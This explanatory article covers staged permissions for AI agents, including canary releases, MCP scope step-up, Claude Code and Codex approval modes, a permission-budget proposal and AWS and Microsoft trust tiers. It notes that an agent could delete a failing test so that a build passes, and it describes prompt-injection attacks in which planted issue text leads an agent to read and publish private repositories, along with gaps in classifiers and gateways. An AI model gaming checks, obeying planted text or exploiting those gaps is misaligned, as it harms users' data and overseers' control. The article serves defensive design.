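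CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a sensor released that February with a new rule format. The format had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

CrowdStrike had tested the format with 12 automated test cases, but every rule in them had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The format also passed a stress test, and the first several rule updates worked on customers' machines, again with wildcards in that field.

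On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. Both had passed a validation program that checked them against the format's definition, which listed 21 fields. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of its list of values and Windows crashed. The earlier updates had provided no evidence about this case, just as using an access token only to read for a month provides no evidence that it can't write.

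CrowdStrike (2024) says it already released its sensor's code in stages, starting with its own machines, but did not do this for rule updates. It sent the faulty file to customers' Windows machines in one step and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

A small canary release would very probably have caught this fault. Machines that received the file crashed soon afterwards, because the sensor applied the new rule the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs. Engineers would have seen the first few machines crash even if they didn't know about the 21st field.

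CrowdStrike has since started canary testing each new set of rules and then releasing it to progressively larger groups of machines, which it calls rings. After each step it waits and collects data before moving on, and it rolls the rules back if it detects a problem. Customers can choose where and when they receive these updates. The company also tests every field with a specific value and has added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list.

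Withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of Windows sensors were online again. A rollback therefore offers less protection when a change can disable the system that has to receive the fix.

### What carries over to agents

A canary limits how many systems a change reaches, but not which operations are possible, which is what permissions control. Suppose a company sends 5% of its support tickets to a new agent whose credential can read every customer's record. Hidden instructions in one ticket could make the agent disclose any of those records, so the 5% limit does little to protect the data. Google notes that its arithmetic for canaries doesn't cover incidents such as data leaks. An agent that can only set priorities can't leak a record through that permission, but it could mis-sort every ticket in the company if nobody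 limits how many it handles.

Dry runs are harder to apply to agents because an agent may act differently the next time. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) reports substantial variation when agents repeated ten data-analysis tasks three times. If an operator asks an agent to rehearse a job and then do it for real, the second set of actions may not match the first. Terraform's saved plan suggests a better method. The agent proposes its actions, software stores them, a person or program checks them, and the software carries out the stored actions without asking the agent again.

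Canary releases suit changes to the agent, such as a new model, prompt or permission. The operator can send 5% of tickets to the changed agent and another 5% to the old version. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one piece of work takes. If customers usually need three days to reopen a badly handled ticket, a one-hour canary will miss the problem. Reopened tickets and corrections by staff are better measures than error codes, because an agent that wrongly closes a ticket has still made a valid request. Since results vary between runs, the operator will need more of this data to see a difference. A canary also won't catch an attacker who waits until it is over.

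### Holding an agent's changes until a check

Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues that stopped all 45 of their risky workflows, applies the saved-plan idea to a whole task. When the agent edits or deletes files, the changes go to a temporary copy. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used in each action, so it can detect when a message draws on a file containing a secret. Before anything takes effect, it checks the file changes and queued actions together. If they pass, it updates the real files and releases the queued actions; otherwise, it discards both.

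In one workflow, a cleanup command stays inside a folder the agent may use. A check on the folder alone would allow it, but the pending deletions show that it would remove far more files than the policy permits. In another, a routine-looking helper command adds data to a sensitive configuration file. The agent's request doesn't mention that file, but the change appears in the temporary copy.

Chen and colleagues also tested recovery with scripted tasks that had gone wrong. Cordon undid the changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. The strongest alternative used Git, a common tool for tracking file versions, to reset the folder and delete new files. It succeeded in 12 trials and failed where the task had changed file permissions.

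In the risky workflows, Cordon's checks raised the mean task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, when every request was granted. Rejecting risky actions reduced the mean to 23.6 seconds because tasks ended early. On ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Cordon can protect only operations that pass through it. If an unsupported plug-in changes another system directly, Cordon may not be able to undo it. The outbox would also be awkward for an agent that needs a reply from an outside service before it can continue.

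*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each change can be undone before letting the agent make it. For every tool that changes something, a person writes down how to reverse the change. POLAR looks for a way to reverse the proposed action and scores that reversal from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores highest, a partial remedy such as a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. If a reversal takes several steps, its score is that of the lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80. For example, if the person is fully confident that a booking can be cancelled but rates the loss from the fee at 0.3, the score is 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7 and POLAR blocks the booking.

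Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, setting and method. The table shows the average task score, from 0 to 1, without any check and with POLAR.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
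| Nemotron-9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

POLAR improved the score in 8 of the 18 combinations. It helped the four weaker models with airline tasks, but the two strongest did worse there and lost roughly half or more of their score in retail. One likely reason is that customers often want things that are hard to reverse, and POLAR's score measures whether someone could undo an action, not whether the customer asked for it.

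Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. They also can't tell how much of the airline improvement came from checking reversibility and how much from blocking more actions. POLAR doesn't test the reversal, so a mistake in the handwritten list could let an irreversible action through. The researchers also built a version that asks the customer to confirm an irreversible action, which might avoid some of the losses in retail, but they report comparative results only for the version that refuses.

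## Coding assistants that begin with read access

Coding assistants also rely on people to confirm risky actions. An assistant can read a project, edit its files, run commands on the developer's machine and call outside services such as GitHub. It usually has to read the code before the other actions are useful, so a developer can withhold those permissions until a task requires them.

A broad access token skips these steps. In the GitHub example from Parkinson and colleagues, the assistant only needs to summarise one repository's issues, but the token lets it write to every repository the user can reach. The user could instead use one of GitHub's fine-grained tokens, restricted to reading that one repository. Parkinson and colleagues say this restriction would have prevented a reported attack in which text planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories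 and publish them.

The narrow token wouldn't cover the user's next task, repairing a failing build, so the user would have to replace or widen it. Users who expect this will be tempted to choose the broad token at the start. Making it easy to add permissions mid-task reduces that temptation.

### Adding a permission during a task

Many assistants reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents find and call tools. An MCP server offers the tools, and the assistant's host program connects to it as a client. For connections over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how the client obtains a token through a method based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Each token carries scopes, which are named permissions.

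The changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025) dates the option of adding scopes step by step to the November 2025 revision. Under the current version, from July 2026, the two GitHub tasks could go as follows, with scope names invented for the example:

1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server replies with a 401, which means that it requires authorization, and names the scope "issues:read".
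2. The client opens a page where the user consents to that scope. It receives a token and reads the issues.
3. The user asks for the build repair, and the client calls a tool that changes a file. The server replies with a 403, the error "insufficient_scope" and the name of the missing scope, "contents:write".
4. The client adds this scope to the ones it requested before and sends the user back to the consent page.
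5. The client repeats the call with the new token. If the server still refuses after a few attempts, the client treats the refusal as permanent.

The server should list every scope the operation needs in a single reply, because requesting them one at a time would interrupt the user repeatedly. It can also base the required scopes on the details of the call, so writing to one repository could require a different scope from writing to another.

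Developers can use the 403 in step 3 to test whether the scope limit works. They can connect with only the read scope, try to change a file in a test repository, and check that the error message includes the missing write scope. A 401 wouldn't confirm the limit, since an expired token produces the same error whatever its scopes.

The server determines how narrow the first token is. If the server's first reply doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the standard, this list is meant to cover only basic use, but if a server publishes all its scopes, the client will get a broad token on the first connection.

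Permissions also accumulate. When the client requests a new scope, it also requests the old ones, because a token with only "contents:write" might no longer let it read issues. The flow has no step for giving a scope back, so once the build works, the assistant can start a third task with the permissions from the first two, even if the third task is another summary.

Some connections don't use this flow. The Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional. Servers that run on the developer's machine and communicate through standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead. If the developer gives such a server the broad GitHub token, no consent page will appear before a write, because the token already allows it.

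Consent to a scope also covers more than the call that triggered it. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent with a valid token may still lack the user's authority for a specific request. A user who consents to "contents:write" for the build repair also allows later writes that nobody discussed. If planted text caused the request for access, the consent page may look the same as it would for a legitimate one, so the user has to notice clues such as being asked for write access during a summary.

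Coding tools have been slow to support the consent step. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a February bug report about the code editor Cursor, describes a user who called a tool without the necessary scope. Cursor showed the error but offered no way to consent during the session, so the user had to log out and start again. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by the software vendor WunderGraph, reports that the company tested an official example client expecting the problem to be solved, and found that it wasn't yet. The difficulty of adding permissions later gives developers another reason to request them all at once.

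### How Claude Code and Codex stage permissions

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that combine an approval setting with a sandbox. The approval setting determines when the agent must ask a person before acting. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. An approval prompt protects the developer only if the person answering it makes a good decision. The sandbox can still block a command that the person approved by mistake, unless the approval was for running it outside the sandbox.

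The table lists settings from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, roughly from narrowest to widest.

| Stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Manual mode: reads run, and most other actions need approval | Read-only mode: reads run, and edits, commands and network access need approval |
| Plan | Plan mode: the agent explores and writes a plan, and edits wait until the user approves it | Read-only mode also serves for planning |
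| Edit | Accept-edits mode: edits and common file commands run in the working folder | Workspace mode with the "untrusted" policy: edits run, and untrusted commands need approval |
| Run commands | Manual mode with an auto-allow sandbox: sandboxed commands run without asking | Auto preset: edits and commands run in the workspace, and network access or outside edits need approval |
| Approve automatically | Auto mode: a second model reviews riskier actions | Auto-review: a reviewer agent handles requests that would otherwise go to the user |
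| Remove the checks | Bypass mode: nearly everything runs | Full access: no sandbox and no approvals |

Developers can start a coding assistant with less than its full permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the earlier default, which prompted the user before every file write and command, as "purposefully conservative". According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode instead. Scripted runs start in Manual mode, where Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to grant it.

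Codex starts with fewer permissions in some folders. OpenAI recommends the Auto preset for folders under version control, where a developer can inspect and reverse changes, and read-only mode for other folders. Depending on the setup, Codex may also stay in read-only mode until the user marks the folder as trusted. That decision concerns the project's files and doesn't depend on how the agent has behaved.

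A stage can allow more than its name suggests. Claude Code's accept-edits mode also lets the agent run the command that deletes files, provided they are in a folder it may edit. In auto mode, Claude Code shows a prompt the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the working folders. One of the possible answers allows that read and all later reads outside those folders, without another prompt.

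Claude Code's plan mode separates planning from applying changes, as Terraform does. Applying a saved Terraform plan makes only the changes in the file, whereas a Claude Code user can approve a plan and switch to auto mode in one step, which removes most later permission prompts for the session. A user who wants to accept the plan but keep reviewing changes can choose to approve each edit.

Asking for an edit doesn't reliably test whether plan mode blocks changes. Plan mode instructs the model not to make changes, so an unchanged file may show only that the model followed the instruction. This matters because Anthropic notes that, in terminal sessions where bypass mode is available, plan mode doesn't keep edits blocked before the user approves the plan.

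Codex comes with a command that runs a program in its sandbox without involving the model. A developer can use it to check that a program can write a file in the workspace but can't write one outside it or fetch a web page. On a Mac, the command can also log what the sandbox denied. These checks are worth repeating after settings change. For example, if someone turns on network access without turning on the filter that limits traffic to approved addresses, commands can contact any address.

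Codex also keeps some folders inside a writable workspace read-only, including the one where Git, a version-control program, stores a project's history and any existing folder of Codex settings. In the cloud version, the setup phase can use the network and any secret keys the task needs. Before the agent starts work, Codex deletes the keys and, by default, cuts off the agent's internet access.

For outside tools, OpenAI relies partly on the tools' own labels. Codex always requires approval before calling a tool labeled as destructive, but a tool that deletes data and carries the wrong label won't trigger this rule. The declarations that Kubernetes uses for dry runs have the same weakness.

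An organisation can also prevent developers from choosing the widest settings to finish a job faster. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own configuration, which permits only the read-only and workspace modes. The configuration also allows network access to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Automatic approval

Claude Code's auto mode checks actions in several steps. The developer's own rules usually apply first. Reads and ordinary edits in the working folder then run without further review, and most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks them.

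During the build repair, the agent could read and edit the code freely, while the classifier reviewed its commands. By default, the agent could also push its changes to the repository and open a pull request (a proposed change for others to review). The classifier would block it from merging a pull request that no person had approved or switching off the automatic tests. But deleting an ordinary failing test may require only an edit in the working folder, so auto mode doesn't guarantee that the agent repairs the build honestly.

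When Claude Code sends an action to the classifier, it includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but leaves out the results of those calls. Text planted in a GitHub issue therefore can't reach the classifier directly. It can still influence the agent, and the classifier then has to recognise the resulting action as harmful. A separate check scans incoming tool results for suspicious content.

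After the classifier blocks an action three times in a row, or 20 times in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next prompt. In an unattended run with no way to ask anyone, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

Users can also state limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes that it would otherwise allow. But it finds this instruction by rereading the conversation, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for a firm guarantee and says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

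Codex's auto-review covers fewer actions. It handles only requests that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox or contacting a blocked address, and work inside the sandbox continues without it. The reviewer rejects critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorised them and no rule forbids them. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

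Users can run Claude Code's auto mode with or without a sandbox. Without one, a harmful command that the classifier approves can use whatever access the developer's machine gives it. With Codex's default arrangement, a harmful command also has to stay within the sandbox or get approval to leave it. A sandbox combined with a reviewer therefore seems safer than a reviewer alone, although neither company's documentation includes a test that compares them.

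### Whether users approve from trust or fatigue

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic argues that frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone can't confirm this, and Anthropic made the argument while presenting a feature that replaces the prompts.

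Suppose users see 1,000 prompts, 20 of which would lead to harm if approved, and they approve 930. A careful group might refuse all 20 harmful actions and another 50 that were merely unwanted. A tired group that refused 70 at random would stop only 1.4 of the harmful ones on average. Both groups approve 93% of prompts, so researchers can't tell them apart without knowing which prompts should have been refused.

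Anthropic also studied how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy Anthropic*, a summary of the study, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 used it in more than 40%. The rate of user interruptions also rose, from 5% at around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

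These two increases are compatible because users who approve every action can reject a bad one at the prompt and have little reason to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to interrupt to stop it. The rise in interruptions is some evidence that fatigue isn't the only explanation, since people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often. But it doesn't show that they interrupted at the right moments or noticed the most harmful actions.

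In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by the Greek Courier, Anthropic wrote that the gradual change suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", but that some users may simply have been adjusting the product to their preferences. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so anyone who disliked the prompts had to change a setting.

The people in each group may differ too. Someone whose agent caused trouble in the first week might never reach 750 sessions, and someone who wanted more automation from the start might use the product more. Either pattern could make automatic approval more common among experienced users even if no one had become more trusting.

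Anthropic also argues that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. One piece of evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. This supports giving a capable model longer tasks, but it is weak evidence for giving it more permissions, because a model can complete a difficult task and still change files it should have left alone.

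The study's figures suggest that experience and convenience both play a part, but they can't show how much each contributes. Parkinson and colleagues propose a more informative test. People would respond to a series of requests, some caused by planted instructions, and researchers would measure how often they approved the malicious ones and how long they took to decide. If people approved faster and caught fewer harmful requests as the prompts continued, that would point to fatigue. If they became more cautious after a bad result or in an unfamiliar repository, that would favour trust based on experience as the explanation.

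Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for several subscription plans, and later versions extended it to other plans. Many new users now start with automatic approval before they have seen the agent do any work. This makes future usage figures harder to interpret, because these users' permissions reflect Anthropic's confidence in its classifier rather than a track record they have observed.

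### Putting a price on permissions

Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege to reduce this burden on people. The planner, the part of the agent that chooses its actions, is shown how much of a budget each permission would use and can give back permissions it no longer needs. A separate program called the issuer grants temporary credentials, maintains the budget and withdraws permissions when necessary. The planner can't change the issuer's limits.

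In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed giving employees tokens to spend on access to sensitive documents, with riskier access costing more. Later researchers designed a system in which people paid for permissions from a budget, but worried that so many decisions would burden them. An AI planner can compare prices before every action without tiring. However, the prospect of an audit won't necessarily make it save its budget, so the issuer has to enforce the limit.

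In one version of the GitHub example, the user maintains a public repository called A, contributes to another called D, and owns 48 private ones.

| Part | Meaning | Setting in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Permissions the agent holds at no cost | Read issues in A and D |
| Envelope | The most the owner will allow without changing the policy | Read and write the contents of all 50 repositories, and open pull requests |
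| Ceiling | Permissions and combinations the agent may never hold | No deletion or administration, and never untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel together |
| Lease | How long an added permission can last | 60 minutes divided by its power weight |
| Budget | What the agent can spend on added permissions | 600 units at most, refilled at 5 units a minute |

The proposal assigns power weights of 1 to reading, 3 to writing and 9 to administration, which means changing settings or other people's permissions. An administrative lease could therefore last just under seven minutes, although the ceiling in this example forbids such permissions altogether. The weights don't reflect how confidential the data is, so reading a private repository still has a weight of 1, and a multiplier accounts for the extra risk.

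The multiplier depends on φ (phi), the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. If the ceiling lists several combinations, the issuer uses the one the session is closest to completing. The multiplier is

s = 1/(1 − φ)

With one of the three dangerous properties, φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and s is 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, but the issuer checks the ceiling first and refuses the request before calculating a price.

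A property stays with the session after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it. If an agent reads private code and then gives up its read permission, the code may still be in the text the model is working from. Without this rule, the agent could read a secret, give up the read permission and then ask for an outside channel to send the secret through.

Repeated requests also become more expensive. Each permission has a surcharge factor h, which starts at 1 and rises by up to 0.25 for each earlier request, including refused ones. The effect of an earlier request halves every 30 minutes. The total price per minute is

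cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where each w is the power weight of one added permission and each h is its surcharge factor. The multiplier applies to everything the agent holds above its baseline, so a new permission that brings the session closer to the ceiling also raises the price of the old ones. Splitting a large request into several small ones doesn't make it cheaper.

### The price of repairing the build

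In the build repair, an agent that reads for six minutes and then adds write access for six more uses 93 units, compared with 240 for an agent that starts with both permissions and keeps them for 20 minutes. The public issues in the baseline count as untrusted input, so s is 1.5 from the start and the first six minutes account for 9 of the 93 units.

Permission to write to a public repository raises s to 3. The read request came six minutes earlier, so the surcharge factor for writing is 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30), or about 1.22. Both permissions together then come to 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute, and about 84 units over the remaining six minutes.

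If the agent that starts with both permissions returned them after 12 minutes, its total would be 144 units instead of 240. In this example, returning the permissions early therefore accounts for 96 units of the 147-unit difference between the two plans, and waiting to request write access accounts for the other 51. The MCP consent flow has no step for returning permissions.

However, the budget wouldn't force the agent to choose the plan that uses fewer units. Starting with 600 units and gaining 5 a minute, the agent that uses 240 would still have 460 left. The difference affects its behaviour only if the planner has some reason to prefer using fewer units, such as an instruction or a reward during training.

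### The same budget during an attack

Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack. At minute 90, the agent starts a new session to summarise the issues in repository D. One issue contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92, the agent follows the instruction and requests read access to one private repository a minute.

Each request is within the envelope. The session now combines untrusted input with sensitive data, so s is 3. The first repository uses about 3.5 units a minute. By the eighth request, the surcharge factor has risen from 1.16 to 2.97, and the agent is using 49.3 units a minute for all eight repositories.

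At minute 96 the agent asks to open a pull request in D, which would let it publish the code. The issuer refuses because this would complete the forbidden combination. The agent tries again at minute 125, after it has lost access to the private repositories, but the attempt fails because the session still counts as containing sensitive data.

The budget stops the agent from adding a ninth repository at minute 100. The issuer grants a permission only if the agent has enough units left to hold all its permissions, including the new one, for ten minutes. With the ninth repository, the agent would use about 59 units a minute, so it would need about 590 units, and it has roughly 450. The issuer combines this request with the next 21 and sends them to the owner together. A single request for 22 private repositories during a routine summary is a much clearer warning than 22 separate prompts. The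 budget runs out just after minute 110, and the issuer withdraws all eight permissions.

By then, the agent had held access to each of the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes without anyone approving it. The ceiling prevented publication, but the budget only limited how much code the agent could read and for how long. A tighter envelope would have helped more, because an agent summarising public issues doesn't need the option to read 48 private repositories. If the owner had excluded them, the attack would have stopped at the first request.

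The budget limits added permissions overall. Starting from a full budget, an agent can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour unless the owner adds more. In a session with two of the dangerous properties, each minute of read access to a repository uses at least 3 units, so the agent could have at most 300 repository-minutes of access, equal to five repositories for the whole hour. This limits exposure but may do little to limit harm, since an agent can disclose a secret within seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that irreversible permissions either fall under the ceiling or require approval each time.

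### What a test would have to show

Elastic least privilege is a proposal that Parkinson and colleagues have simulated but not tested in an implementation, so it is unknown whether agents could do useful work within the budget.

In practice, someone has to label every tool correctly, because an agent could publish private code through a tool that the issuer wrongly believes can't send data outside. The rule that properties stay with a session would also block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner made an exception. An attacker who couldn't steal anything could still make the agent spend its budget and stop working on its real task. Prices might also help the attacker, since a higher price can reveal which repositories contain sensitive data.

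The baseline would also need regular review. The system would suggest that the owner add a permission if the agent requests it in enough recent tasks, and remove baseline permissions that go unused. This could prevent repeated requests for something the agent needs every day. But a series of reasonable additions could eventually recreate the broad token, so Parkinson and colleagues want owners to review the whole baseline over time, not just each new suggestion.

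GitHub already provides some of what this requires, since an app connected to it can obtain tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. To limit write access to 20 minutes, developers would need to revoke the token early or route the agent's requests through a program that stops accepting the token after that time. They would have to measure how long the cutoff takes in a prototype, because requests already in transit could still succeed.

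Parkinson and colleagues suggest an experiment with four groups of runs to test whether prices affect a planner's choices. Agents in one group would receive no information about permissions, and those in another would be told to prefer weaker ones. The remaining two groups would see prices, but only one would have an enforced budget. Using the ToolPrivBench tests, researchers would record how often each agent chose a tool with more power than it needed. They would also measure how many tasks the agents completed and how much added authority they held over time. If visible prices worked without a budget, developers could use them with little extra machinery. If only the enforced budget made a difference, the proposal would be useful because of the issuer's limits, not because prices changed what the planner chose.

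## Earned permission tiers at Amazon and Microsoft

Elastic least privilege puts a price on each permission, but the price doesn't depend on how well the agent did on earlier tasks. In other designs, the agent starts in a low tier, a named level of authority, and moves up or down based on its track record. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published a detailed pattern of this kind, and an engineer at Microsoft has described a system like this that repairs faults in the company's cloud network.

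### Amazon's score and tiers

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a pattern in which every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in testing. Software then scores the agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, using a weighted average of five measures. The table shows this calculation for an invented agent that does accurate work but has a weak safety record.

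| Measure | What it covers | Weight | Example score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether results match what the task required | 25% | 90 | 22.5 |
| Safety | Respect for limits, use of permitted tools, detection of hostile content | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| Consistency | How closely tool use follows the agent's earlier pattern | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| Compliance | Reasoning before acting, adherence to guardrails | 20% | 90 | 18 |
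| Efficiency | Avoidance of needless retries and waste | 15% | 80 | 12 |
| Total | | 100% | | 82.5 |

A total score of 82.5 puts an agent in the third of four tiers. An agent loses its tier when its score drops below the tier's minimum, but it needs a score five points above that minimum to move up into the tier.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed for promotion | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
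| T1: Probation | 0–40 | None | Read and list, with two tools visible |
| T2: Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write as well, but a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3: Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, while software flags anomalies for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with review only afterwards |

The five-point margin prevents an agent whose score hovers around 71 from gaining and losing permissions every few actions. Two agents with a score of 73 can also be in different tiers, if one is already in T3 and the other hasn't reached 76.

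An agent can be promoted only if its score stays above the threshold for the whole 50-action window. If the first score requires a full window, a new agent needs about 100 actions before it can leave T1. AWS doesn't explain how it scores an agent with a shorter history, or whether an agent that scores 82.5 can skip T2.

T1 allows only reads and lists, so the 50 clean actions behind an agent's first promotion are all reads and lists. They are weaker evidence of how it will handle writes than of how it handles reads.

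### What the safety floor can miss

In a weighted average, high scores on some measures can offset a low score on another. An agent that scored 0 on safety and 100 on the other four measures would still total 80, enough for T3. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum safety score, and an agent that falls below it moves down immediately, whatever its total.

AWS doesn't specify the safety-score floor. The agent in the example, which has a safety score of 60, would stay in T3 if the floor were 50 but lose that tier if it were 70. AWS also doesn't specify whether a demoted agent drops one tier or returns to T1.

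Even a high floor might not catch a single serious mistake. Suppose the safety score is a plain average over the window, which AWS doesn't confirm. If an agent disclosed a customer's medical record and scored 0 for that action, but scored 100 for the other 49, its safety score would still be 98 and its total would fall by only 0.4 points.

AWS does demote an agent after a single event if a filter finds a known prompt-injection phrase in a tool call, and the filter also blocks the call. An operator would probably want similar triggers for other events, such as a payment to the wrong account. The filter could also demote an agent for doing its job, for example if a customer writes a known attack phrase in a support ticket and the agent copies it into an internal note. AWS calls these filters a fast first pass and relies on the permission rules to block what they miss.

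Operators' decisions also affect the safety score. If they reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score can't exceed 70. With perfect scores elsewhere, that agent would total 94, enough to stay in T4 but not to enter it. This signal weakens at higher tiers, though. In T4, people review actions only afterwards, so they have few proposals to reject.

Another weakness is that a coding assistant may lose points on the consistency measure for doing what the user asked, because moving from summarising issues to repairing a build changes its pattern of tool use.

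### Enforcing a tier outside the agent

A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tier. It checks each call against rules written in Cedar, an access policy language, in which a rule that forbids an action overrides every rule that permits it. In T1, a forbidding rule blocks writing, executing and deleting. Promotion removes the rule, and demotion puts it back. The gateway also hides blocked tools from the agent, but it still checks every call, so the limit doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

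The operator still has to test the gateway by sending a harmless write with a T1 agent's credential, because a good score isn't evidence that the gateway works. After promoting and then demoting a test agent, the operator should send the write again, because the agent would keep its promoted authority if the demotion changed the recorded tier but not the rule.

When one agent passes work to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies. A T1 agent can't get a T4 agent to delete a record for it, which prevents one form of the confused-deputy problem. In an emergency, an operator can add a single rule that denies everything, and AWS says the gateway then typically stops all tool calls within seconds.

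Updates are harder to handle. AWS justifies the pattern by noting that an agent can become unreliable after a change to its prompt or model. Each change to the prompt, settings or tool definitions triggers tests, and one unauthorised tool call in a hostile test case blocks the release. But AWS doesn't say whether the new version keeps the old one's score. If it does, the new version has permissions that only the old one earned. If every change instead sends the agent back to T1, an agent updated weekly may never get past that tier.

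AWS reports no outcomes for the pattern, names no company that used it, and doesn't compare error rates with those of agents on fixed permissions. The weights and ranges are a template for readers to adapt, and the post gives no evidence that 50 actions or a five-point margin works better than other values.

### Microsoft's network-operations agents

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that has been used in production, in which agents diagnose and repair faults in routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls. One agent classifies the incident, a second plans the repair from written playbooks, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks that it worked.

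The system has five levels of autonomy:

- **Level 0, advisory:** the agent suggests an action and an engineer carries it out.
- **Level 1, supervised:** the agent acts after an engineer approves.
- **Level 2, monitored:** the agent acts alone and an engineer reviews the result.
- **Level 3, autonomous:** the agent handles approved categories of incident without human involvement.
- **Level 4, self-improving:** the agent can also revise its own procedures.

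Amazon's tiers mostly widen the set of operations an agent can perform, from reading to writing to executing, while Microsoft's levels reduce supervision of the same operation. This gives Microsoft more relevant evidence at the start, because an agent that recommends restarting a router builds a record on that specific task. Before the agent touches any equipment, engineers can compare its recommendations with what they would have done. Level 4 weakens this advantage because an agent that rewrites its procedures no longer works the way it did when it earned its level.

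Promotion depends on five measures: the share of incidents the agent resolves correctly without help, the average time to a confirmed repair, the share of its actions that were unnecessary or wrong, how often automatic rollbacks occur, and how often people override it. The agent has to meet a threshold on every measure for a minimum period, so strong results can't make up for a weak one, as they can in Amazon's total. Malik doesn't give the thresholds or the length of the period.

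Demotion usually applies to one category of incident. If the agent starts failing at firewall faults, it drops to a lower level for those but keeps its authority over router faults. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to level 0. Repeated human overrides lead to a review and possibly a demotion.

Other safeguards apply at every level. Before a repair, the system checks which services would be affected if it went wrong, whether there is enough spare equipment to cover for the device, and whether other repairs are under way nearby. It blocks repairs that could affect too much and passes them to engineers. It also saves the device's configuration before the repair and restores it if the checks afterwards fail.

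### How much the Microsoft results show

Malik reports that after several months of gradual deployment, the agents resolved over 90% of incidents of well-understood types without human help. Repairs that used to take hours took minutes. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and none of these repairs had an effect customers could see. Malik also reports no critical incidents.

The results come from a single author at the company that built the system. Malik doesn't say how many repairs the agents made, how many fault types they covered, or exactly how long they ran. Without the number of repairs, readers can't tell how many unnecessary repairs a rate just under 5% represents. They also can't judge the 'no critical incidents' result, which is much stronger evidence after a million repairs than after a hundred.

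The 90% figure also covers the easier part of the work, since engineers still handled novel and rare faults. The system lets agents repair a type of incident autonomously when they handle it well, so a high success rate among autonomous repairs partly results from this selection.

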